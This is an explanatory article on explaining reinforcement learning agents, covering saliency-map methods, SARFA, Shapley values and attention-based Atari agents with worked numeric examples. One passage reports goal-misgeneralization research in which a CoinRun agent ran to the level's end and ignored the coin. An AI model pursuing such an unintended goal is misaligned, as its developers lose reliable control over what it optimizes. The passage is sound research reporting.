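# Saliency maps and reward decomposition as explanations of reinforcement learning agents

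## What is there to explain in a reinforcement learning agent's decision?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent observes a situation, chooses an action and receives a number, the reward, that scores the result. Over many repetitions, training adjusts the agent so that its actions earn more reward. Engineers have applied the method to video games, robots, medical treatment plans and self-driving cars, and it is now one stage in the training of large language models. In most current agents, a neural network chooses the actions. The network often has hundreds of thousands of adjustable numbers or more, and people cannot tell from reading them why the agent chose a particular action.

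The field of explainable reinforcement learning tries to answer that kind of question. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviews more than 250 papers. The field's methods include saliency maps and reward decomposition. A saliency map is a picture that marks how strongly each part of the agent's input affects its output. Reward decomposition splits the reward into named kinds, such as time saved and collisions avoided, and the agent learns a separate forecast for each. The two methods explain different things, and the difference is easier to see once the basic terms are defined.

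### States, rewards and values

At each time step, the agent receives a description of its situation, called the state, and picks one of the available actions. The environment then returns a reward and a new state. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy, written π. A policy may map each state to a single action or to a probability for each action.

An agent that always grabbed the largest immediate reward would play most games badly. Training therefore aims at the return, which adds up all the rewards from now on and counts later ones for less:

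R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much less later rewards count. Suppose one action earns a reward of 1 now and 10 one step later, and then the game ends. With γ = 0.9, its return is 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10. A second action that earns 6 at once and nothing afterwards has a return of 6, so the agent chooses the first. With γ = 0.4, the first action's return is only 1 + 0.4 × 10 = 5, so the agent chooses the second. The agent sees the same scene in both cases, so no picture of the scene could explain the different choice.

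Because the future is uncertain, agents work with expected returns. The state value V(s) is the expected return from state s if the agent follows its policy. The Q-value Q(s, a) is the expected return if the agent first takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. The state value is the average of the Q-values, weighted by how often the policy picks each action. If a car's Q-values are 8 for braking and 4 for swerving, and it brakes three times out of four and swerves otherwise, the state value is 0.75 × 8 + 0.25 × 4 = 7.

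Neural networks only estimate these quantities, and the estimates can be badly wrong. These errors matter less for explaining a choice, because the agent acted on the estimates and an explanation has to report what it acted on.

### Agents that rank actions and agents that output a policy

*Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) introduced the deep Q-network, or DQN. Its input is the last four frames of a video game, each shrunk to 84 by 84 grey pixels. It outputs an estimated Q-value for each action the game allows (between 4 and 18, depending on the game). The agent's policy is simply to take the action with the highest estimate, except that during training it sometimes acts at random to explore. Training replays stored moves and adjusts the estimate for each one towards r + γ max Q(s′, a′), the reward received plus the discounted Q-value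 of the best action in the next state.

Mnih and colleagues replaced every positive reward with 1 and every negative reward with −1 during training so that the same settings would work on every game. They noted that the agent could then no longer tell large rewards from small ones. The Q-values of such an agent are forecasts of these clipped rewards rather than of game points.

An actor-critic agent has separate outputs for choosing actions and predicting return. In A3C, the version that Mnih, Badia and colleagues (2016) described in *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, both outputs come from one network with shared lower layers. The actor gives a probability for each action, and the critic gives a single number, the estimated state value. Training makes an action more probable if the return that followed it was better than the critic's estimate, and less probable if it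 was worse. During play, the agent chooses actions using only the actor's probabilities, and the critic's number does not compare actions. An explanation of the agent has to account for both outputs, so *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (Greydanus, Koul and colleagues, 2018) presents one saliency map for the actor and another for the critic.

### Why Atari games

Many experiments on explaining agents use games for the Atari 2600, a home console from 1977. In *The Arcade Learning Environment*, Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues (2012) turned these games into a research platform. They wanted tasks that were varied, interesting, and made by an independent party, so that experimenters' preferences could not shape the test. The console had over 500 games. The game score supplies the reward, the screen is 160 by 210 pixels, and the joystick allows 18 actions. A modern computer can run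 the games at up to 6,000 frames per second, compared with 60 in normal play. The software can also save the state of a game and return to it later.

DQN made the platform famous. It learned seven games from the pixels and the score, beat all earlier methods on six of them and beat a human expert on three. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) lists it among the successes that had drawn attention to the platform, but also raises concerns about how differently research groups were evaluating their agents. By 2020 a single method had succeeded at 57 games, as the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) recounts.

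The games also suit explanation research because they are visually simple. A Pong screen holds a ball, two paddles and a score, so people can name nearly everything an agent might be using. But the original DQN had only three hidden layers, and each trained network played one game, so findings about agents of this size may not carry over to the far larger systems of 2026.

High scores on these games also mean less than they seem to, because researchers usually train and test an agent on the same unaltered game. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, tested agents on altered versions of 17 games. Most alterations made the game easier. For example, in one version of Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a road, all the cars stand still. Every type of agent performed worse overall on the altered versions.

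### One swerve, two questions

If a self-driving car swerves left on a wet road with a cyclist, a puddle and a parked van ahead, a passenger may want to know which part of the scene mattered. For example, would the car still have swerved to avoid the puddle if the cyclist had not been there? The passenger may also want to know which expected gain or loss mattered. Gajcin and Dusparic (2022), in *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, give driving as an example of a task that requires an agent to balance speed, safety and comfort. The swerve may have lowered the expected loss from a collision, and it may also have saved the time the car would have lost by braking behind the cyclist.

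Answering either question leaves the other open. Two cars might both swerve because of the cyclist, one to avoid a collision and the other to avoid slowing down. A map of the important parts of the image would mark the cyclist in both cases without showing this difference. Two cars might also both swerve to reduce the expected loss from collisions, one in response to the cyclist and the other in response to a reflection in the puddle. A chart of expected gains and losses could then look identical for both.

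Saliency maps help explain which parts of the scene influenced the agent's decision. A common way to make one is to blur a patch of the input and measure how much the output changes. Reward decomposition helps explain which gains and losses the agent expected. The agent learns a separate Q-value for each kind of reward, and a bar chart can compare them. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Milani, Topin and colleagues, 2022) places saliency maps in the category of feature importance, and reward decomposition in a category of explanations that draw on the training process and the structure of the task.

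### Reliance

If the car swerved because of the cyclist, it would not have swerved had the cyclist been absent. More generally, an agent relies on a feature if changing that feature, with the rest held fixed, changes what the agent does. We often cannot establish this by observing the agent's ordinary behaviour, because the features that matter and those that do not tend to vary together.

In Pong, the computer opponent moves its paddle up or down to follow the ball, so the paddle's height is a good guide to the ball's height. In a normal game, an agent that used the opponent's paddle could look much like one that used the ball. Blüml and colleagues separated the two features by building a version in which the opponent's paddle stands still while the ball travels towards the agent. They report that agents do worse when the opponent is hidden or behaves differently, as one would expect if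 the agents rely on its position.

The definition's requirement to hold the rest fixed is hard to meet in practice. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, point out that blurring or masking pixels produces images that the game could never generate, and a network's response to such an image may be a poor guide to its response to a real change in the game. They prefer to alter the underlying state of the game, for example by shifting a wall of bricks, and let the game redraw the screen. Even then, changing one thing can change others, since moving the agent also changes its distance from everything else.

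The other difficulty is that an agent's output can change without changing its action. Suppose a DQN agent's Q-values are 4.0 for left and 3.0 for right, and blurring a patch lowers the value for left to 3.2. A saliency map would mark the patch because the output changed, but the agent would still go left because left has the higher value.

Safety researchers care about what an agent relies on because it can score well for reasons that fail once conditions change, and its score does not reveal this. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on CoinRun, a platform game, with the coin always at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to reach the coin reliably. When they put the coin elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level as competently as before. In training, going right and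 going to the coin had earned the same reward. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses this experiment to explain how an AI system can acquire a goal its developers did not intend. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained small maze agents on one goal and then another, and found that preferences from the first stage persisted after the second. They note that developers also train frontier AI systems in several stages, though the study's evidence comes from toy mazes.

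### Faithful, convincing and useful

An explanation is faithful if it correctly describes what produced the agent's output. It is plausible if it seems logical and coherent to its audience. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey of large AI models, stresses that an explanation can be plausible without being correct. Separately, an explanation is useful if it helps people do something, such as predict the agent's next action.

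An explanation can be faithful or useful without being both. Suppose engineers tell passengers that a self-driving car slows down near schools, when it actually responds to the speed-limit signs that usually stand there. This explanation is unfaithful, but passengers who believe it will predict the car's behavior well until they pass a school without a sign. A printout of every number in the car's neural network would be perfectly faithful, but passengers couldn't use it to predict what the car will do.

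Experiments on image classifiers provide evidence of the gap between plausible explanations and sound behaviour. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes tests in which the researchers knew what shortcut a classifier could take. Training that produced more plausible explanations did not reliably reduce shortcut use, and training that improved the classifier's behaviour did not reliably make its explanations more plausible.

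Measuring faithfulness is hard because nobody can observe the decision process directly. Researchers use indirect measures that rest on different assumptions, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis on language models, warns that the conclusions can vary with the task and the model. Measuring usefulness requires experiments with people, which were scarce for a long time. Milani and colleagues found user studies in only 12 of the 49 papers they surveyed. They add that asking people whether they believe an explanation is useful is not enough, since people can believe an inaccurate explanation is useful.

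### Single decisions and whole policies

A saliency map of one video frame or a chart of Q-values for one state explains a single decision, such as the car's swerve. Researchers call such explanations local. Someone deciding whether to buy the car would rather know how it drives in general, which requires a global explanation, one that covers the whole policy. One example is a policy summary, a short selection of clips that shows how the agent behaves in important states. One way to choose the clips is to rate each state by the gap between its highest and lowest Q-values, since a wide gap means the worst action is expected to earn much less reward than the best. Milani and colleagues observe that this method picks out extreme moments but shows little about how they fit together. Saulières adds an intermediate target, the explanation of one particular sequence of actions.

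Explanation methods also differ in whether they are applied after training (post-hoc) or built into the agent's design. For example, a researcher can compute a saliency map by perturbation for an agent that somebody else trained, without altering it. A developer can instead make the policy a decision tree, which people can read directly, or include an attention layer, a part of the network that weights regions of the input before the rest of the network uses them.

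Reward decomposition fits this division awkwardly, and the surveys disagree about where it belongs. Gajcin and Dusparic list it as post-hoc. Milani and colleagues say it cannot be post-hoc, because the designer has to split the reward before training. The second view seems better for practical purposes. Anyone can draw the bar chart after training, but the method in its standard form needs an agent that learned separate Q-values during training, and most agents learn only the total.

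## How is a saliency map of an agent computed?

The Pong agent that Greydanus and colleagues studied turns an 80-by-80-pixel image into a few numbers. A saliency map scores each of the 6,400 pixels for its effect on the agent's output, so whoever makes the map must first choose which output to explain. For a DQN agent, it is usually the Q-value of the action the agent took. For an actor-critic agent, it may be the critic's estimate of the state value or the actor's action preferences, and these two choices can produce quite different maps.

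The next step is to work out how the pixels affect the output. One way is to work backwards through the network's calculations, which takes little computation but requires access to the network's weights. The other is to change part of the picture, run the network again and compare the outputs. This works on any agent but requires many extra runs.

### Gradient maps

Before 2018, most saliency maps of deep reinforcement learning agents were gradient maps. A network's output is a complicated function of its input, but a linear function approximates it well close to any one frame s₀. Iyer, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks*, write this as

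Q(s, a) ≈ wᵀs + b, where w = ∂Q(s, a)/∂s at s = s₀

The list w, called the gradient, has one entry per pixel. An entry of 2 means that brightening the pixel by 0.01 would raise the Q-value by about 0.02. The map shows the size of each entry, often without its sign. If the network has several outputs, each has its own gradient. The table of all these gradients is the Jacobian, so some papers use the term Jacobian saliency. The software used to train networks already computes gradients, so it can produce a map with only one forward pass and one backward pass.

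*Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Schaul and colleagues, 2015) uses gradients to draw separate saliency maps for the two parts of a Q-value. The network splits into two branches. One estimates the state value V(s), and the other estimates each action's advantage, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), which is how much better or worse the action is than the agent's usual play from that state. The value map shows |∂V/∂s|, and the advantage map shows |∂A/∂s| for the best action. In the racing game Enduro, the value map was strong on the score display and along the road, especially at the horizon, where new cars appear. The advantage map was faint when the road ahead was clear and strong when a car was directly in front, which makes sense because steering hardly matters on an empty road. The paper's figure covers only two moments of this one game.

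A gradient measures only the effect of tiny changes to the pixels. Suppose the Q-value of firing rises from 2 to 5 as an alien's pixels brighten from black to mid-grey, then stays at 5 up to white. If the alien is white, the gradient there is zero and the map doesn't highlight the alien, although turning it black would lower the Q-value by 3.

Greydanus and colleagues object to gradients for a different reason: the gradient covers every possible change to the pixels, including faint speckle across the whole screen that corresponds to nothing in the game. They found the gradient maps of their own agents poor and hard to interpret. Some agents also have no gradient. The chess program Stockfish, for example, chooses moves partly by searching ahead, and that search has no derivative with respect to the board.

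### Passing relevance back through the network

Layer-wise relevance propagation also works backwards from the output, but it divides up the output instead of measuring a slope. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019) applied it to Atari agents. The procedure first treats the output, say a Q-value of 6, as an amount of "relevance". Each neuron splits its relevance among the neurons that feed into it, and each of those adds up the shares it receives, then splits the total the same way. The procedure stops at the pixels, where adding the shares for the red, green and blue channels gives one score per pixel.

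The splitting rule is up to the researcher. For most layers of the Atari agents, the rule was

Rᵢ←ⱼ = (α · zᵢⱼ⁺ / Σᵢ zᵢⱼ⁺ + β · zᵢⱼ⁻ / Σᵢ zᵢⱼ⁻) · Rⱼ

Here Rⱼ is the relevance of the upper neuron j, and Rᵢ←ⱼ is the share of it that goes to the lower neuron i. The contribution zᵢⱼ is the activity of neuron i multiplied by the weight connecting it to j, and the plus and minus signs mark positive and negative contributions. Suppose three neurons contribute 3, 1 and −2 to a neuron whose relevance is 6. With α = 1 and β = 0, only positive contributions count, so the shares are ¾ × 6 = 4.5, ¼ × 6 = 1.5, and 0. The shares add up to 6, so the total relevance is conserved, which is the method's defining property.

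The researchers used other rules in the bottom layers. One splits relevance in proportion to the squared weights and ignores the activity of the lower neurons. This matters for Atari screens, where a black pixel has the value 0. Its contribution zᵢⱼ is therefore always 0, so the rule above could never give it relevance, even if the agent's choice depended on that spot being empty.

Relevance propagation needs only one forward pass and one backward sweep. Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, chose it as their main method for that reason and because its maps are sharper than gradient maps. They used it on agents trained with two actor-critic algorithms and two algorithms that learn Q-values. They added up the relevance of all the pixels in each object, such as the ball or a paddle, and averaged the totals over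 50 frames instead of inspecting the maps by eye. They then repeated their main comparisons with gradient maps and blur maps, which was sensible because a single method's settings can affect its maps a lot.

The relevance scores divide the output among parts of the picture, but they do not predict how the output would change if the picture changed. If a ball with 10% of the relevance vanished, the Q-value might fall by far more than 10%, or not at all. With α = 1 and β = 0, the map also omits everything that pushed the output down.

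### Blurring one patch at a time

Perturbation methods do change the picture. The simplest version covers a patch with a grey square, but the square brings its own colour and edges, and the network may respond to those. Greydanus and colleagues wanted to remove information while adding as little as possible, so they blurred the patch instead. For a frame I at time t and a patch centred on pixel (i, j), the altered frame is

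Φ(Iₜ, i, j) = Iₜ ⊙ (1 − M(i, j)) + A(Iₜ, σ = 3) ⊙ M(i, j)

A(Iₜ, σ = 3) is the whole frame after a Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of 3 pixels, and ⊙ means multiplying pixel by pixel. The mask M(i, j) sets how much of the blurred copy to mix in at each pixel. It is a bell-shaped bump centred on (i, j) with a variance of 25 (a standard deviation of 5 pixels). If the bump peaks at 1, the centre pixel comes entirely from the blurred copy, a pixel 5 away is 61% blurred, one 10 away is 14% blurred, and one 15 away hardly changes, so the patch has no visible edge. Blurring the ball in Pong smears it over its surroundings, which the method's inventors say makes the agent less certain where the ball is.

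Next comes the comparison of outputs. The actor in these agents computes a raw number for each action, called a logit, and a function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum. The policy score of a patch is half the squared change in the logits, and the value score is half the squared change in the critic's estimate:

S_π(t, i, j) = ½ ‖π_u(I₁:ₜ) − π_u(I′₁:ₜ)‖²

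S_V(t, i, j) = ½ (V(I₁:ₜ) − V(I′₁:ₜ))²

π_u stands for the list of logits, I₁:ₜ for all the frames up to now, and I′₁:ₜ for the same frames with only the latest one blurred. The actor and critic share a network, so one run supplies both scores. Greydanus and colleagues tried probabilities in place of logits and got less sharp maps. They overlay the policy map in blue and the value map in red.

Scoring every pixel of an 80 by 80 frame would take 6,400 runs of the agent's network. Centring a patch on only every fifth pixel in each direction reduces this to 16 × 16 = 256 perturbed runs, plus one on the original frame. The coarse map is then enlarged to the size of the screen. A video of a 2,000-frame game still takes more than half a million runs, but the network is small, so each run is fast.

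This method is closely related to the gradient, because the change in output after a small blur approximates the slope in the direction from the sharp frame to the blurred frame. Greydanus and colleagues suggest that restricting the change to this direction makes their maps easier to interpret than ordinary gradient maps, since blurring the ball means more to a viewer than random speckle.

### Masking whole objects

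A blur map marks a region, and a viewer still has to guess which object in it mattered. Iyer and colleagues remove objects one at a time. Their software finds each object by template matching, which slides a small picture of, say, a ghost across the screen and looks for places that match. It then paints the object over in the background colour to make a new state sₒ, and the object's score is

w = Q(s, a) − Q(sₒ, a)

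The score can be positive or negative. If the Q-value of moving right is 5 with a cherry on the screen and 3 without it, the cherry scores 2 and counts as a "good" object. If removing a ghost raises the Q-value from 5 to 8, the ghost scores −3 and counts as "bad". The blur method squares the change, so its scores don't show whether an object is good or bad.

Iyer and colleagues say the method requires 2k runs for k objects. Since the original frame is the same each time, k + 1 runs would be enough, and either number is far below 256 on a typical Atari screen. But somebody has to supply a template for every kind of object, and the method cannot show that the agent relies on something without a template, such as a stray pixel that happens to predict the reward. A grid of blurred patches could show this because it covers the whole screen.

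### Separating the choice from the value of the state

Suppose a DQN agent has three actions with Q-values of 5, 4 and 1, so it takes the first. Perturbation A lowers all three values by 1. Perturbation B lowers only the first by 1, which ties it with the second. Perturbation C lowers the first by 1 and swaps the other two. The table compares three ways of scoring these perturbations. The last column is SARFA (Specific and Relevant Feature Attribution), which Puri, Verma and colleagues (*Explain Your Move*, 2019) designed for cases like these.

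| Perturbation | New Q-values | Half the squared change | Drop in the chosen action's Q-value | SARFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4, 3, 0 | 1.5 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 4, 4, 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.38 |
| C | 4, 1, 4 | 9.5 | 1 | 0.25 |

Half the squared change is ½(1² + 1² + 1²) = 1.5 for A and ½(1²) = 0.5 for B, so a map based on it would mark A's patch three times as strongly. However, the first action still leads by exactly 1 after A, while B reduces that lead to 0. The object score is 1 in every row, so it does not distinguish the perturbations.

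Greydanus and colleagues applied their formula to an actor's logits rather than to Q-values, but logits have the same weakness. If a perturbation adds the same amount to every logit, the action probabilities stay the same, but the formula still gives a nonzero saliency score. Huber, Limmer and André (2021), in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, point out that researchers often overlook that Q-values reflect both how good the state is and how the actions compare.

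Wang and colleagues report that for one agent playing the submarine game Seaquest, the average state value was about 15, while the gap between the Q-values of the best and second-best actions was only about 0.04. If perturbing a patch lowered every Q-value by 1%, each would fall by about 0.15, nearly four times that gap, but the agent would still choose the same action.

SARFA first turns the Q-values into relative preferences with softmax:

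P(s, a) = exp Q(s, a) / Σ exp Q(s, a′)

The sum is over all actions. If â is the action the agent took and s′ is the perturbed state, the first quantity to compute is Δp = P(s, â) − P(s′, â), the drop in the preference for that action. In the example, P(s, â) = 148.4 / (148.4 + 54.6 + 2.7) = 0.7214. Perturbation A lowers every Q-value by the same amount, which cancels out in the fraction, so the preference stays at 0.7214 and Δp = 0. Perturbation B lowers the preference to 0.4879, so Δp = 0.2335.

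The second ingredient checks whether the perturbation rearranged the other actions. SARFA leaves out â, applies softmax to the remaining Q-values before and after the perturbation, and computes the Kullback–Leibler divergence D between the results. D is zero when the two distributions match and grows as they differ. Then

K = 1 / (1 + D)

S = 2KΔp / (K + Δp)

S is the harmonic mean of K and Δp, which is low whenever either of them is low. Perturbation B did not touch the other two actions, so D = 0, K = 1, and S = 2 × 0.2335 / 1.2335 ≈ 0.38. For A, K is also 1, but Δp = 0 makes S zero. Perturbation C has the same Δp as B, but swapping the other two actions gives D ≈ 2.72 and K ≈ 0.27, which brings S down to about 0.25. (Huber and colleagues print K as the divergence itself. That would raise the scores of the features that the method is meant to play down, so the definition of Puri and colleagues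 is the one to use.)

SARFA introduces only a new way of scoring. It works with any perturbation and needs one run per perturbed input. In chess, Puri and colleagues treat each square as a feature and remove every piece except the kings, one at a time, so a position needs at most 30 perturbed runs. For Atari, they use the blur from Greydanus and colleagues.

In one chess example, Stockfish plays a bishop to b6 and traps the black rook and queen. Removing White's queen lowers the value of every move, so the older methods mark it as important, though it has no part in the trap. SARFA gives it a low score because removing it barely changes the relative preference for the bishop move. This seems right if the map is meant to show what the move depends on.

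The case for K is weaker. In the same position, removing a black pawn on c6 makes a different bishop move, to b4, more attractive. Puri and colleagues regard the pawn as irrelevant to the move to b6 and want it to score low. But if a player asks why the program did not move the bishop to b4, the pawn is much of the answer. SARFA is better suited to explaining what supports a move than why the alternatives were worse.

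SARFA scores also depend on the scale of the Q-values. If the Q-values of two actions differ by 0.04, as in Seaquest, softmax gives the actions preferences of about 0.51 and 0.49. A perturbation that reversed their order would change the agent's action, but it would lower the preference for the original action by only 0.02 and score about 0.04. The scores can rank patches within a frame, but comparing them between agents or games would be misleading.

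### Pictures that the game never draws

Every perturbation method assumes that the network's response to the altered image indicates something about its response to the original. But the game never draws a blurred ball or a ghost-shaped patch of background, so a large change in the output may only be an arbitrary response to an unfamiliar input. Puri and colleagues acknowledge this problem for SARFA, since a perturbation can remove the paddle from Pong.

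The map also depends on how a patch is hidden. Occlusion sensitivity, the simplest method that Huber and colleagues compared, slides a block of one colour over the screen. In most Atari games a black block resembles the background, so it works much like deleting whatever was there, but on a bright background it would look like a new object. RISE multiplies the frame by many random masks and scores each pixel by the agent's average output over the masks that left it visible. LIME cuts the picture into irregular segments, deletes different combinations of them, and fits a simple model to the results. In tests, Huber and colleagues found that each method, including blurring, mainly showed how sensitive the agent was to that method's own kind of perturbation.

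Removing features also can't show whether an absence matters. In chess, an open file may be the whole reason for a rook move, but it has no piece to remove. Puri and colleagues suggest testing such squares by adding pieces, but leave this to future work.

Changing one feature at a time can also miss features that matter. Suppose a driving agent brakes if it detects either a red light or the brake lights of the car ahead. When both are in view, hiding either one doesn't change the agent's action, so both score zero, even though hiding them together would make the agent drive on. A method has to test combinations of features to detect this.

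### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. Here the players are features of the state, such as a car's speed or a square on a board. For each combination C of the other features, one works out how much the result v changes when feature i joins the combination, and then takes a weighted average over all combinations:

φᵢ = Σ [|C|! (n − |C| − 1)! / n!] · (v(C ∪ {i}) − v(C))

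Here n is the number of features. The weights make φᵢ the average change when feature i becomes known, taken over every order in which the features could become known. This is the only way of dividing the full change among the features that meets four conditions: the shares add up to the full change, features with identical effects get equal shares, a feature with no effect gets nothing, and the shares for a weighted sum of games are the same weighted sum of the shares for each game.

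*Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2023) shows that earlier work had applied the formula to policies and value functions without settling what the answers meant. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) distinguishes three choices of v, the result to be shared out: the probability of an action, the return the agent goes on to earn, and a prediction of that return, such as the value function.

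Their example is a car that always follows the arrows on road signs. The sign at the first junction shows a right arrow and a distance of 10 miles, and the sign at the second shows a left arrow and a distance of 2 miles. The reward is -1 for each move and 10 for arriving, so the return is 8 from the first junction and 9 from the second.

- **Action.** With neither feature known, the car could be at either junction, so the probability of turning right is 0.5. Knowing the arrow raises it to 1, and so does knowing the distance, because only the first junction has a sign for 10 miles. Each feature's share is the average of 0.5 (if it becomes known first) and 0 (if second), which is 0.25.
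- **Performance.** Turning left at this junction leads to the destination by an equally short route. The car earns 8 whatever it knows there, so both shares are 0.
- **Prediction.** With neither feature known, the predicted return is the average of 8 and 9, or 8.5. Either feature brings the prediction down to 8, so each gets a share of −0.25.

The same sign therefore has a positive, zero or negative score depending on which quantity is shared out, and confusing these quantities can mislead. In the 2023 paper, an agent plays noughts and crosses against a perfect opponent and has to block a line. Sharing out the value function gives every square a score of zero, because an optimal agent always draws, so the predicted return is always 0. Sharing out performance gives credit to the opponent's two marks, because an agent that did not know about them might fail to block and lose.

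Beechey and colleagues find v for a partial set of features by averaging over the states that the agent actually visits and that match the known features, so no impossible states enter the calculation. In the road-sign example, however, this method gives the distance half the credit for a turn that the car based on the arrow alone. Filling in the unknown features independently of the known ones instead gives the distance a share of zero, which is correct if the aim is to measure reliance. But this requires running the policy on signs that do not exist, such as a right arrow with 2 miles. Beechey and colleagues prefer the first approach but allow for the second. When features always occur together, neither approach provides both realistic inputs and a clean test of reliance.

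The number of combinations doubles with each feature, so the nine squares of noughts and crosses have 512 combinations and the 16 squares of a small Minesweeper board have 65,536. With 6,400 pixels, exact calculation is impractical. Calculating Shapley values for performance takes even more computation, because it requires playing the game on from each case to see how much reward the agent gets. The 2023 paper proposes sampling the combinations and grouping features, and *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also addresses approximation. For now, Shapley values are best suited to agents whose inputs are a few meaningful quantities.

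### What a single frame leaves out

A single frame of Pong does not show which way the ball is moving. DQN therefore takes four frames at once, and a gradient map can cover all four. The agents of Greydanus and colleagues receive one frame at a time and carry information forward in a memory of 256 numbers, which the network updates at every step. The blur method alters only the latest frame, not the memory. If the memory already holds the ball's path from several frames ago, blurring the ball now may change the agent's output very little, so a blank patch on the map would not show that the ball was unimportant to the decision.

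Greydanus and colleagues ran a rough test of the agent's memory by shrinking its values by 1% and measuring how much the policy changed. In Pong and Breakout, the effect was largest just before the ball reached the paddle, while in Space Invaders they found no clear pattern. They warn that the policy may be unusually sensitive to any disturbance just before the ball arrives, when a small error can lose the point. Weakening the signal from the current frame by 1% at the same moments would help show whether memory has a special role then.

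## Do attention layers built into an agent show what it uses?

A blur map takes hundreds of extra runs of the network for every frame. An attention layer provides a map with almost no extra computation, because the agent already computes a weight for each region of the image before choosing an action. Anyone can record these weights during play and draw them over the screen. The agent uses these weights, but the map is not necessarily faithful, because the action also depends on what the network does before and after computing them.

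### From the agent's memory to a map

Mott, Zoran and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning Using Attention Augmented Agents*, built an attention layer into an Atari agent. The agent's image-processing layers first turn the screen into a 27 by 20 grid. Each location in the grid has two lists of numbers, a key and a value. The agent uses the key for matching, and the value holds the information that the agent can receive from that location. Both lists include a code for the location's position.

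The agent also has a memory that carries information from one time step to the next. A small network turns the memory's last state into a query q, a list as long as a key. The layer then computes

score(i, j) = q · K(i, j)

A(i, j) = exp score(i, j) / Σ exp score(i′, j′)

answer = Σ A(i, j) V(i, j)

K(i, j) and V(i, j) are the key and value at location (i, j), and the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. The second line is a softmax over locations, so the weights A are positive and add up to 1. If there were only four locations, with scores of 3, 1, 0 and 0, their weights would be 0.81, 0.11, 0.04 and 0.04. The answer is the weighted average of the four values, and the map shows the weights as brightness.

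The agent computes four queries at each step and so produces four maps. Researchers call each query, with its map and answer, a head. The four answers are the only route by which the current frame reaches the part of the network that chooses actions. (That part also receives the queries, the previous action and the previous reward.)

This bottleneck did not hurt the agent's play. Its median score over 57 games was 407% of the human level, compared with 285% for a similar agent without attention. The maps also look sensible. In Ms. Pac-Man, one head's bright area runs along the paths ahead of the player. In Breakout, a head settles on a point in the ball's path, and the agent moves towards the ball once the ball reaches that point.

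### Three checks on the maps

Mott and colleagues compared the attention maps with blur maps of the same agent. After more than 200 frames of play, they made one blur map for the action probabilities and another for the estimated state value. In their Ms. Pac-Man example, blurring affected the action probabilities most near the player, where one head's attention map was bright, and the state value most along the paths further ahead, which another head's map covered. They concluded that the two kinds of map correspond well.

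This is encouraging but weak evidence. The paper reports no measure of overlap, only a match judged by eye, and having four heads to choose from makes it easier to find one that matches.

As a second check, the researchers pasted a fish into the image in Seaquest, at a time and place where fish never appear. The agent's attention moved to the fish, and the agent turned and fired at it. The shot could not destroy the fish, which existed only in the image, so the agent turned back and fired again. The fish clearly caused the behaviour. But an agent without an attention layer might have fired too, so the test doesn't establish that the attention map shows everything the agent was using.

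The third and most informative check tested whether the agent collected a lot of information from the many dim locations, which would make the map misleading. The researchers set every weight below a tenth of the map's maximum to zero and rescaled the rest. Over 15 runs per game, the agent scored 88% of its usual score in Breakout, 89% in Ms. Pac-Man, 98% in Space Invaders and 116% in Seaquest. The uncertainties ranged from 11 to 29 percentage points, so none of these scores is clearly different from 100%. The agent could therefore do without the dim locations in these four games.

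However, the image-processing layers give each grid location information from an area of at least 20 by 20 pixels on the screen. These layers also have their own memory, which mixes information from neighbouring locations at every time step, so information can spread across the grid before it reaches the attention layer. A bright spot on the ball could therefore mean that the agent is using information about a paddle some distance away.

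### Free-Lunch Saliency

In *Free-Lunch Saliency via Attention in Atari Agents*, Nikulin, Ianina and colleagues (2019) tried to produce a saliency map without lowering the agent's score. They added a small module to a standard Atari network, between its image-processing layers and its decision layers. The module computes one positive number for each location and multiplies the location's features by it. These numbers do not have to add up to 1, unlike softmax weights, and dividing them by their sum lowered the score in most games.

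The two main versions are called Sparse and Dense. The Sparse version keeps the standard image-processing layers and produces coarse maps. The Dense version produces sharper maps because each location in its layers covers a smaller part of the screen. But to fit in memory, the Dense network has to add up the features over all locations, which discards information about position.

They trained five agents of each kind per game and compared the maps with human eye movements from Atari-HEAD, a dataset of 44 hours of eye-tracked play. The table gives average game scores and one of their three measures of agreement with gaze, the shuffled AUC, which tests whether a map is brighter where people looked in this frame than where they looked in other frames. A perfect map scores 1 and a random one 0.5.

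| Game | Score, no module | Score, Sparse | Score, Dense | Gaze agreement, Sparse | Gaze agreement, Dense |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeamRider | 6,949 | 6,634 | 866 | no data | no data |
| Breakout | 618 | 624 | 532 | 0.53 | 0.70 |
| Enduro | 3,808 | 5,094 | 2,114 | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 4,874 | 5,421 | 4,977 | 0.52 | 0.61 |
| Seaquest | 1,920 | 2,440 | 1,368 | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| Space Invaders | 3,867 | 9,359 | 1,549 | 0.66 | 0.42 |

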